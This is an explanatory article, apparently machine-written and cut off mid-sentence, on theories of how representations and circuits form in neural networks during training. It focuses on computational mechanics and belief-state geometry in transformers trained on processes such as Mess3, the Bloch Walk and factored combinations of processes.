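# How internal structure forms in neural networks during training: the competing theories

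## What forms inside a network, and how researchers watch it form

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the output fits a body of data. This process forms two kinds of internal structure. Representations are the ways the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) encode information about the input. Circuits are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training rule but not this structure, and researchers have proposed several competing theories of when and why it forms.

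### Training

A training run has four ingredients, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list as architecture, data, task and learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output matches the data. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a fragment of one), and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The learning rule is usually a variant of gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest as the weights θ change, so each step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction:

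θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how gradient descent can reduce the loss slowly at first and then quickly. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is the input itself. For an input of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². If both weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss falls only from 1.00 to 0.99 in the first ten steps. It is 0.75 after twenty steps and below 0.01 after thirty. The update rule is the same throughout, but the gradient is tiny while both weights are near zero and grows as they grow.

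Researchers follow larger runs through checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at chosen points in training. An experimenter can in principle record every weight, activation and gradient. But Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, said in a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely get to see more than one run of a large model.

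### Transformers, and one circuit

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. The vector is the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions: a head compares a "query" at one position with "keys" at others, and copies in "values" from the positions that match best. MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time and pass its vector through a bank of neurons with a nonlinear response. Since every component adds its output, the stream after ℓ layers is a sum:

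h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k from 1 to ℓ

h_0 is the vector that represents the input token. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on mechanisms inside networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the ease of analyzing transformers part by part to this sum. If we ignore a rescaling step, we can study each component's contribution as a separate term.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit, found in a model trained on Python code, that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. In the earliest MLP layer, a "quote detector" neuron is positive on an opening mark of either kind, and a "quote type" neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in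 a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type forward, so the model outputs the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by freezing parts of the model at their average activation. The model still did the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit's own nodes. Circuits this clean are unusual. The researchers had forced nearly all of the model's weights to zero during training, and circuits for the same tasks were roughly sixteen times larger in ordinary models with a comparable loss.

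### Three places to look

Researchers look for structure in a network's activations, in the components that cause a behaviour, and in the shape of the loss around the weights.

Researchers usually study activations with a linear probe, a linear map fitted to read a chosen quantity, such as whether a token lies inside a quotation. Fitting a probe at successive checkpoints can show roughly when a representation forms. Each checkpoint needs a new probe because representations drift during training, which makes old probes less accurate. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues add that low accuracy does not prove the information is absent. One test of use is to erase the probe's direction from the activations and see whether behaviour changes, although a redundant copy elsewhere can keep behaviour intact. Biderman, Khan and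 colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that some interpretability methods give plausible results even on networks with random weights. Structure in a representation may come straight from the input, so researchers need to compare the trained network with the untrained one before attributing that structure to training.

In ablation, researchers test a component's causal role by removing or replacing its output and observing what breaks. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input, and the choice affects the result. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these variants on a single scale, where +1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Where a standard ablation falls on this scale depends on the data. They then studied four language models judging statements true or false, and measured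 81 units downstream of the neurons that carried most of the verdict. For 68 of the units, the contribution to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main neurons. Removing the main signal also weakens this opposition, so the behaviour partly survives and the ablation understates what the main neurons did. Backup components can also be misjudged because they can look irrelevant while the primary components work, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing the primary set and then ranking the remaining components by how much their own ablation effects have grown.

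Even a perfect ablation of a finished network would not show how the network developed. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, even though they seem essential in the finished network.

The shape of the loss is the least intuitive of the three. In the two-weight network, a = b = 1 solves the task, but so does a = 2 with b = ½, or any other pair whose product is 1. These solutions form a curve, and the loss rises only when the weights move off it. Large networks have far more freedom to change their weights without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how many directions the loss constrains near a given solution, with lower values meaning simpler solutions. A change in the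 LLC between checkpoints can show that the network has moved to a different kind of solution, but researchers need other tools to find out what the new solution computes.

The number is also an estimate, obtained by sampling weights at random near the checkpoint. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for the same trained model shifted steadily with the sampler's settings, so comparisons only make sense when those settings are held constant. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that if the sampler's steps are too large, the standard method can return plausible but wrong values without obvious warning. A modified sampler tested in that paper failed outright instead, which is more useful because it reveals the problem.

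### Bayes' rule

Some of the theories rest on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after one has seen data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

The prior, P(H), is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the data, and the posterior, P(H | D), is its probability afterward. Suppose a box holds nine fair coins and one loaded coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. The prior for the loaded coin is 10 percent. If the first flip is heads, its posterior is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 15 percent. If every flip after that is also heads, the posterior rises to 42 percent after four flips, 54 percent after five and 92 percent after ten. The loaded coin becomes the more likely hypothesis at the fifth flip, although each flip provided equally strong evidence.

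The same reasoning applies when the hypotheses are settings of a network's weights. After n training examples, the posterior for a setting w is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−n L_n(w)), where φ is the prior and L_n the average loss on those examples. Because n multiplies any difference in loss, a solution with a slightly lower loss can start with a much lower probability and still end up with nearly all of it as n grows.

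### Three meanings of "phase transition"

Papers on training use "phase transition" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Most loosely, it means that a metric such as the loss or a test score changes a lot within a short stretch of training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) describes this usage as colloquial. It refers only to the observed change, not to the mechanism behind it.

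A posterior switch has a precise mathematical definition. It happens when most of the posterior probability moves from one region of weight space to another as the number of examples passes a critical value, as with the coins. The definition describes a change as the amount of data grows, and it doesn't involve gradient descent.

Escaping a saddle point is an event in the training process itself. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some direction. The two-weight network has one at a = b = 0, where raising both weights together lowers the loss. When a run starts nearby, its loss stays nearly flat and then drops, as it did in the thirty steps above.

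An S-shaped curve by itself shows only that a metric jumped. That the other two occur together is still a conjecture. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, proposed that posterior switches underlie the plateaus and drops seen in training. In the very small network they studied, each drop in the loss coincided with a rise in the estimated LLC. This result is suggestive, but it is far from showing that the link holds for a language model.

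### The puzzle and five proposed causes

The average loss of a language model usually falls so smoothly and regularly during training that laboratories forecast its final value. Particular abilities and components can still appear within a short window. A well-known example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found a similar pattern for grammar in one training variant of the language model BERT, where phrase-level performance jumped clearly while the loss on ordinary held-out text declined gradually.

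A smooth average loss can hide abrupt steps, because many S-shaped curves with different timings add up to a smooth total. Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times to look for such steps in a small model trained to add three-digit numbers. Grouping by the whole loss recovered the positions of the digits, but the skill of carrying a digit showed up only after they also split each example's loss change by direction of movement in weight space. A smooth average is therefore not evidence that the learning underneath is either gradual or abrupt. An ability can also jump while the circuit behind it grows slowly.

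The theories disagree about why the parts form and why they form in the order they do. Computational mechanics attributes structure to the task of prediction. On this theory, a network must track its belief state (the probabilities of the process's hidden states, given the symbols so far) to predict a process well, and its activations take on the geometry of those belief states. Singular learning theory attributes structure to a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, which shifts towards more complex solutions as data accumulate. Theories of gradient-descent dynamics attribute it to the path of the weights, which can linger near one saddle point after another and add a piece of structure at each escape. On the competition account, several solutions to the same task develop side by side, and the one that training strengthens most survives. According to accounts based on data statistics,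 the frequency and simplicity of patterns in the training data determine what forms and when.

### Is there a theory of training yet?

Researchers in 2026 disagree about how close the field is to a scientific theory of deep learning. In April, Simon and colleagues argued that such a theory is emerging and proposed calling it "learning mechanics". They pointed to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, empirical laws relating loss to scale, a better understanding of training settings, and regularities that recur across models. In June, Biderman and colleagues wrote that the field is "far from having a scientific theory of AI".

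The gap exists partly because the two groups apply different standards. Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse, aggregate quantities, and they grant that working up to large language models will take considerable time. Biderman and colleagues ask whether researchers can predict a model's properties before a run ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and design training to produce a chosen property. Researchers can predict final loss, but they mostly can't predict capabilities and biases. Both groups agree that researchers should focus on the training process.

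*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response to the April paper, accepts that some theory is likely but finds little evidence that it will be broad or useful, since most of the work so far has recovered phenomena that were already known. The reviewer's main exception is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, and even those could have come from experiment. One commenter suggested instead that the missing piece is a theory of data. The reviewer replied that what a network generalises from its data also depends on the learner, and Simon and colleagues likewise expect to need both.

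The evidence so far on internal structure warrants caution. Barez and colleagues reported in November that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective. In these studies, researchers first dissect the finished mechanism and then trace it back through the saved checkpoints.

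## Computational mechanics: structure as the geometry of optimal prediction

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who founded the research organisation Simplex, reverse the usual order of work on internal structure by starting with theory. They choose a data source whose rules they know, calculate the belief states that an ideal predictor of that data would track, and then look for those states in the activations of a network trained to predict the next token. In the founding experiment, Shai, Marzen and colleagues calculated that the belief states would form an intricate fractal, and then found that fractal inside a small transformer (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

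### What a predictor has to remember

Computational mechanics comes from physics. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) traces it to methods for identifying chaos in turbulent fluids. The word "computational" refers to how a process stores and transforms information, not to computer simulation. James Crutchfield and his collaborators asked what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Remembering everything would work, but much of that information would not improve the predictions.

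Computational mechanics groups together all pasts that give identical probabilities to every possible future, and calls each group a causal state. The causal states and the moves between them form the ε-machine, which *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) presents as the exact solution to the problem of minimal optimal prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that no smaller set of states predicts as well and that the optimal set is unique.

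Predicting a sequence usually takes more work than generating it. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever. Suppose an observer who knows this rule joins partway through and sees a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that came up 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so its probability is two-thirds. If another 1 follows, the first must have been the fixed one and the second the random bit, so a 0 comes next. The process has only three states, but the observer also passes through several states of partial knowledge.

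The mixed-state presentation maps all these states of knowledge and the tokens that lead from one to another. It is itself a hidden Markov model (HMM), whose states are beliefs. In *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) trace the idea to the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced such beliefs more than half a century earlier. For a process whose statistics don't change over time, the causal states correspond to the beliefs an observer keeps returning to.

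### The update rule

An HMM moves between unseen states and emits a visible token at each move. One matrix per token is enough to define it. The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. An observer's belief is a row vector η, with one probability for each hidden state. When token x arrives, the new belief is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

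where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is just the sum of the entries in the numerator. That sum is also the probability that the observer gave to x before seeing it. The rule is Bayes' rule, with the old belief as the prior. Before the first token, the best belief is the long-run share of time that the process spends in each state.

Shai and colleagues ran their main experiment on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x = 0.05 and otherwise stays put. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability α = 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. These numbers give the following matrix for A:

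| | Emit A, go to state 1 | Emit A, go to state 2 | Emit A, go to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The top-left entry is 0.9 × 0.85, the probability of staying in state 1 and emitting A. The matrices for B and C are the same with the states' roles exchanged.

The process spends equal time in its three states, so the observer starts from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, multiplying by T(A) gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), which sums to 0.333, and dividing by that sum gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next token is B, multiplying by T(B) gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), which sums to 0.163, and the belief becomes (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now favours state 2 but still gives state 1 more than a third of the probability, because this process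 rarely changes state and sometimes emits the wrong token.

| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, then A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens in a different order but end in different beliefs, so counting tokens is not enough to predict Mess3 well.

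### Why the beliefs form a fractal

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The update for A maps this triangle onto a smaller one near the first corner, with corners at about (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), (0.374, 0.593, 0.033) and (0.374, 0.033, 0.593). The updates for B and C produce matching triangles near the other two corners.

After the first token, every belief lies in one of these three smaller triangles. None of them covers the middle of the original, where every state has a probability below 37 percent, so the figure has a hole there. The next token squeezes the whole figure, including the hole, into each of the three triangles. Each further token repeats this and adds smaller copies inside the existing ones. The triangles overlap a little near the sides, which makes the result messier than a textbook fractal.

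Jurgens and Crutchfield treat belief updating as an iterated function system, a fixed set of maps that a random process applies one after another. Because each map pulls points closer together, the beliefs settle onto a single set of points, the attractor. This set can be infinite even when the process has only three states. This happens when the current state and the next token don't fully determine the next state, as in Mess3. In Zero-One-Random they always do, and the number of beliefs is small. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) plots the beliefs for several other three-state models, and many of the plotted sets are also fractals.

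### The founding experiment

The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3 had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers, and a context of ten tokens. They trained it for a million steps on batches of 64 newly generated sequences. It received only strings of As, Bs and Cs, with no information about the hidden states.

The researchers then took every possible input, calculated the correct belief at each position, and recorded the activation a in the final layer. They fitted a linear probe, b ≈ Wa + c, choosing W and c to minimise the squared distance from the correct beliefs. When they plotted the probe's output in the triangle, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004.

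Two checks suggest that the triangle reflects structure in the activations rather than the flexibility of a probe with 64 inputs. When the researchers fitted the probe on 20 percent of the data, it did about as well on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the target fractal but destroys its link to the contexts, the probe sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The pattern was also much less accurate at early checkpoints, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, later repeated the experiment from 16 random starting points and again recovered the beliefs with a linear probe.

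Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though. With the settings above, the probability of each next token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the matching state. The next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs, at a smaller scale. A network that linearly represented only those probabilities would produce the same picture.

### Same next token, different futures

A sharper test needs contexts with the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the one after it, such as 01 and 10 in Zero-One-Random. After 01, the next bit is the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 10, because the observer can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. But the token after next is certain to be 0 after 01, and is 0 only a quarter of the time after 10. Training on the next token gives the network no reason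 to produce different outputs in these two contexts, but a predictor that merged them would lose information it needs one step later. If a network keeps such contexts apart, it is tracking more than its immediate output.

Shai and colleagues ran this test on a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The process has five hidden states and 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The pairwise distances between beliefs as represented in the network closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

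The probe recovered the beliefs only from the activations of all the layers joined into one vector, not from any single layer, including the last. Part of this makes sense in hindsight, because no attention follows the last layer. Nothing stored there can help at later positions, so the network can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Shai said that they had not been looking for this result and that the theory explained it afterwards. Riechers added that it was still unclear why the network would discard the distinctions, since nothing prevents them from persisting.

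This is the more important of the two experiments, but its evidence is somewhat thinner. A probe on several layers at once has several times as many inputs to fit, and the paper's shuffling and cross-validation controls were for Mess3. Simplex seems aware of the problem. In a later review of the blog version of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai regretted leaving out the XOR experiment and wrote that a team at Simplex was looking for ways the theory fails, partly through more precise tests of next-token versus far-future representations.

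Some outside evidence points the other way. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how models trained on board-game moves transfer to new tasks that depend on the position. The models tended to group together different positions with the same legal next moves, which a belief-tracking network should avoid. However, the test concerned what the models did with new tasks, and a distinction can be present in a model's activations without affecting how the model extrapolates. The two findings are therefore in tension, but they don't directly contradict each other.

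### How attention approximates the update

Belief updating is recurrent, since each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention works in parallel. A head reads all earlier positions at once and adds up what it finds, and what it copies from a position depends on that position alone. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what belief updating becomes under this restriction. Each earlier token contributes its own correction to the starting belief, as if it were the only token in the context. For Mess3 their equation amounts to

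r = π + Σ (1 − 3x)ⁿ (b(zₙ) − π), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

Here π is the starting belief, zₙ is the token n places back, and b(z) is the belief after seeing z alone. The factor (1 − 3x)ⁿ shrinks the influence of older tokens, because the process may have changed state since it emitted them.

The earlier numbers illustrate the error this restriction introduces. A single A raises the belief in state 1 from 0.333 to 0.850, a correction of 0.517. After two As, adding the corrections gives 0.333 + 0.517 + 0.85 × 0.517, or about 1.29, which isn't a possible probability; the correct value is 0.975. The sum is too high because it counts the second A as fresh evidence, even though the first had already made it likely.

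A layer of this kind should therefore build a distorted fractal first and then correct it. Piotrowski and colleagues looked for both fractals in one-layer transformers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most and, unlike a probe, has no target to fit. The activations formed the distorted fractal after attention and the correct one after the MLP, which can transform them nonlinearly. The head's attention weights depended almost entirely on the distance between tokens and decayed as the formula predicts, and the vectors it copied pointed towards the corners of the triangle.

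The most convincing result is a confirmed prediction about how many attention heads the network needs. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. At x = 0.5, their weights are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head should be unable to produce both signs. The network with one head formed an incomplete geometry and made worse predictions. With two heads, one supplied the positive terms and the other the negative ones, and the network formed the correct geometry.

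The formula for the distorted fractal was accurate for α between about 0.2 and 0.6 and less accurate outside that range, and two of the token embeddings pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction. The researchers describe what the MLP does but can't fully explain how it does it. Still, their analysis connects the geometry to a circuit, which a probe could not do.

In a 2025 progress report, Simplex argued that the training data largely determine a network's representations and behaviour on similar data, while its behaviour on unfamiliar data also depends on the architecture.

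### Beliefs that are not probabilities

Infinitely many HMMs can generate exactly the same data. A network is trained only on the data, which don't determine which HMM's hidden states its beliefs should be about. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, argue that the network represents the smallest linear description of the process, which is unique up to a linear change of coordinates.

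This smallest description may be a generalised HMM, which has the same update rule as an HMM, but the entries of η and the matrices need not be probabilities. They can be negative, as long as every sequence of tokens still gets a valid probability. The vector η is then no longer a distribution over hidden states, although it still determines the probability of every future. Some processes that would need an HMM with infinitely many states have a generalised HMM with only a few dimensions.

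Quantum systems are a special case. The state of a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, corresponds to a point in a ball, where points on the surface represent certainty and points inside represent uncertainty. Riechers and colleagues constructed the Bloch Walk, a four-token process that a single qubit can generate but no finite HMM can. An optimal predictor's beliefs about this process lie in a flat disc through the ball, and each token moves the current belief towards one of four points on the rim. With the settings used in the experiment, the first token moves it about 27 percent of the way from the centre to the rim. No finite quantum system can generate another process, called Moon, but a three-dimensional generalised HMM can.

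The researchers trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on Mess3, the Bloch Walk and Moon, and fitted linear probes to the activations of all layers together. In transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the similarities between represented beliefs matched those in the smallest description almost perfectly, with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. A rival classical model, which predicts from the last three tokens, fit less well, with R² between 0.36 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and Moon. Networks with random weights gave poor fits.

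The networks run on ordinary arithmetic, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of the most compact description. The experiment rules out only one classical alternative, which the researchers chose because its beliefs had as many dimensions as the networks' hidden vectors. It does support the claim that very different architectures trained on the same process arrive at the same geometry, and that this geometry needn't be a triangle or any other simplex.

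### Where the argument stops

The case for belief geometry begins with Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem that a predictor with an internal memory must retain all information from the past that helps predict the entire future, if it predicts each next token as well as possible. A recurrent network fits this description because its hidden state is its only link to earlier tokens, but a transformer can look back at the tokens themselves. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious", and hypothesize that the information must be present somewhere across the layers at each position.

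The qualifier "across the layers" is needed because a network's final layer may not hold the full belief state, as happened in the XOR network. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some data a next-token predictor's output head can receive an input that is not a belief state. The same holds for models that predict several tokens at once.

Real networks are not optimal either. Farrugia-Roberts notes that a finite transformer can't express the exact Bayesian belief. In one run a hundred times as long as the original, the probe's error eventually stopped falling, rose and began to level off. The network may have been converging to a nearby representation that it could express.

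Even where the information must be present, nothing in the theorem requires a linear encoding. There is a natural argument for one. The probability of any future w is η T(w) **1**, which is linear in the belief, and *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to justify linear probes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds that contexts with nearby vectors must make similar predictions, so distances in this space mean something. (The same paper studies how a network might split a large belief into smaller parts.)

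But a transformer's output layer computes logits, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, and then exponentiates them, so the probabilities aren't a linear function of the activations. A network could also store its beliefs as log-odds, which carry the same information with a different geometry. The most direct counterexample is a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand. According to Shai and colleagues, it solves the XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

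So linear encoding is a finding about the networks that gradient descent produces, and it still needs an explanation. When Filan asked whether there was a good one, Shai said there wasn't, and that computational mechanics doesn't specify how or where the beliefs should appear. Riechers agreed that there was "definitely something to explain". In their 2025 paper, Riechers and colleagues point to the linear relationships among probability distributions over the future. These relationships explain why this geometry is the natural one to look for, but not why training finds it when other solutions would predict equally well.

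A list of the states an ideal predictor should distinguish also doesn't predict what a transformer will do on sequences held out of training, as *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out. To predict whether a transformer would generalise to these sequences, the researchers had to add assumptions about its architecture.

Scale is a further problem, because the full set of beliefs for language, or even for a realistic board game, would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. Any network that represents these beliefs must therefore compress them. Evidence from natural text is still slight. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one group of features for which both prediction and intervention supported the belief interpretation. In his own review of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual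 Stream*, Shai calls the research programme "a bet" that could fail to be useful at scale.

The most serious gap in computational mechanics as a theory of how structure forms is that it does not describe what happens during training. The theorem describes a predictor that has already reached the lowest possible loss, and it includes no learning rate, starting weights or gradient. A network could form the Mess3 triangle gradually or in a few abrupt steps, and either would be consistent with the theorem. Riechers told Filan that most of the work so far concerned what to expect once a model is well trained, and that how the structure should emerge was still being studied.

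## How belief geometry develops over training

Most of what researchers know about when belief geometry forms comes from experiments. They typically fit a new linear probe at each of many points in training and measure how far its output is from the correct beliefs. The error usually falls quickly at first and then slowly for a long time, roughly in step with the loss. Two other findings don't follow from optimal prediction. Transformers trained on several processes at once begin by splitting their beliefs into separate parts, even where this makes their predictions worse. In one very long run, a network came close to the ideal beliefs and then drifted slightly away from them.

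### The first training curves

Shai and colleagues looked at a few checkpoints of their Mess3 transformer and described the fractal as emerging gradually. Checkpoints with a more accurate fractal also had a lower loss.

Riechers and colleagues tracked networks throughout training on the Bloch Walk, a four-token process that a single qubit can generate. They refitted the probe at each epoch and expressed its error as a fraction of the untrained network's error. In both a transformer and an LSTM, the error fell by more than 80 percent in the first 20 to 40 epochs, and it fell fastest when validation loss was also falling fastest. The fit to the rival classical model stayed poor throughout, so there was no sign that the networks passed through that approximation first.

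An epoch in these experiments was usually 200 batches of 128 sequences, and a full run lasted 20,000 epochs. Taken at face value, the results show that most of the geometry formed in the first 0.2 percent of training. However, the researchers also report saving checkpoints only every 100 epochs, which is hard to reconcile with a curve that changes within 40 epochs, so the exact time scale is uncertain. They also used a single random seed.

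Riechers and colleagues take the close link between probe error and loss as a sign that the geometry helps the network predict. The Bloch Walk is a weak test of this. If b_x and b_z are the two coordinates of a belief in the disc, the next-token probabilities with their settings are

0.25 ± 0.069 b_z for two of the tokens, and 0.25 ± 0.069 b_x for the other two.

These four probabilities fully determine the belief, as the next-token probabilities do in Mess3. As a network gets better at predicting the next token, a probe will therefore tend to recover the belief more accurately, whether or not the network tracks anything about later tokens.

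Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, used data that separate the two more clearly. Each of their sequences came from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. The source stayed the same for the whole sequence, and both sources used the same three tokens. A predictor has to work out which source is active while also tracking the hidden state within it. If w is the probability of the first source, the full belief is

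(w η₁, (1 − w) η₂)

where η₁ and η₂ are the beliefs the observer would hold if certain of each source. The vector has six entries that sum to one, so it varies in five dimensions, while the next-token probabilities vary in only two.

The probe error still fell with the loss in every layer after the first. Once the loss leveled off, the error in each layer settled at its own minimum, and deeper layers took longer to reach theirs. This suggests that the deeper representations kept improving for a while after the predictions stopped improving.

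The probe explained about 98.5 percent of the variance in the beliefs on held-out contexts in the trained network, and about 45 percent in an untrained one. Random weights still preserve some information about the tokens, and a linear probe can evidently use it to roughly estimate the belief.

Ray and colleagues found the cleanest geometry when they started training from small weights. They suggest that small weights may put the network into rich training, in which its features change a great deal, rather than lazy training, in which they barely change. If so, the size of the initial weights affects how clearly the geometry appears, although the theory of optimal prediction does not include it.

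### Two ways to hold several beliefs

A text depends on many hidden variables, such as its language, its topic and the position in the current sentence. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of variables, so it matters how a network stores its beliefs about them.

Take two hidden factors, each of which can be in state a or state b. An observer gives the first factor a 70 percent chance of being in state a, and the second a 40 percent chance. If the factors are independent given the tokens seen so far, the probabilities of the four combinations are products:

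| | Second factor in a | Second factor in b |
|---|---|---|
| First factor in a | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| First factor in b | 0.12 | 0.18 |

A joint representation stores the whole table, which has four entries, three of which can vary freely because they sum to one. A factored representation stores only the 0.7 and the 0.4, each in its own direction, and multiplication recovers the whole table from them.

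This works only if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the tokens so far, learning the state of one would tell the observer nothing more about the other. Suppose instead that the observer knows the two factors always match, but not which state they are in. The correct table then has 0.5 in two opposite corners and zero elsewhere. Each factor alone has a 50 percent chance of being in state a, but this is also true when all four combinations are equally likely, so a factored representation is the same in both cases.

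For the beliefs to stay independent as tokens arrive, each token's matrix must split into one smaller matrix per factor:

T(x) = T₁(z₁) ⊗ T₂(z₂) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(z_N)

Here z₁ to z_N are the parts of the token x, one for each factor, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. If the starting beliefs are also independent, the observer can apply the usual update rule to each factor separately.

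For N factors with d-dimensional belief vectors, the joint form varies in d^N − 1 dimensions and the factored form in N(d − 1). Five three-dimensional factors give

joint: 3⁵ − 1 = 242  
factored: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10

With ten three-state factors, a joint representation of beliefs needs 59,048 dimensions, while a factored one needs only 20. The factored world hypothesis is that training leads networks to the factored representation. If it holds widely, it eases the objection that the beliefs needed for natural language would never fit in a residual stream.

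### Five processes in one stream of tokens

In February 2026, a team at Simplex tested the hypothesis on data made from three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. At each step, each process emitted one symbol, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations. The team encoded each combination as a single integer token and added a start-of-sequence token, for a vocabulary of 433. The four-layer transformer received only these integers, with no indication that each combination stood for five separate symbols.

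A linear probe recovered the beliefs about all five factors, and its error fell together with the loss. This doesn't show whether the network represented the joint table or a separate belief for each factor. The belief about one factor is a sum of entries in the joint table, so a linear probe could recover it in either case.

The number of dimensions is more informative. The team used principal component analysis to count the directions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance in the final layer's activations. The count was about 100 before training, fell below ten early in training, and then settled at 11. A joint representation would have needed about 136 directions for the same threshold. After the count settled, the loss and the probe error kept falling slowly.

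A narrow network might represent its beliefs in factored form only because it has no room for the joint form. The team therefore repeated the experiment with residual streams of up to 480 dimensions, nearly twice what the joint form requires, and the networks still used the factored form.

The hypothesis also predicts that the five beliefs occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning that every direction used for one belief is at right angles to those used for the others. To locate the subspace for one factor, the team varied that factor's symbols, held the other four sequences fixed, and found the main directions in which the activations changed. They then compared the sum of the five subspaces' sizes with the size of their union. Before training, the sum was far larger than the union, so the factors must have shared directions. By the end of training, the sum was 14 and the union was 12.

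That comparison is weaker than it looks, because two lines at a narrow angle also span two dimensions without being orthogonal. A second test measured the angles directly:

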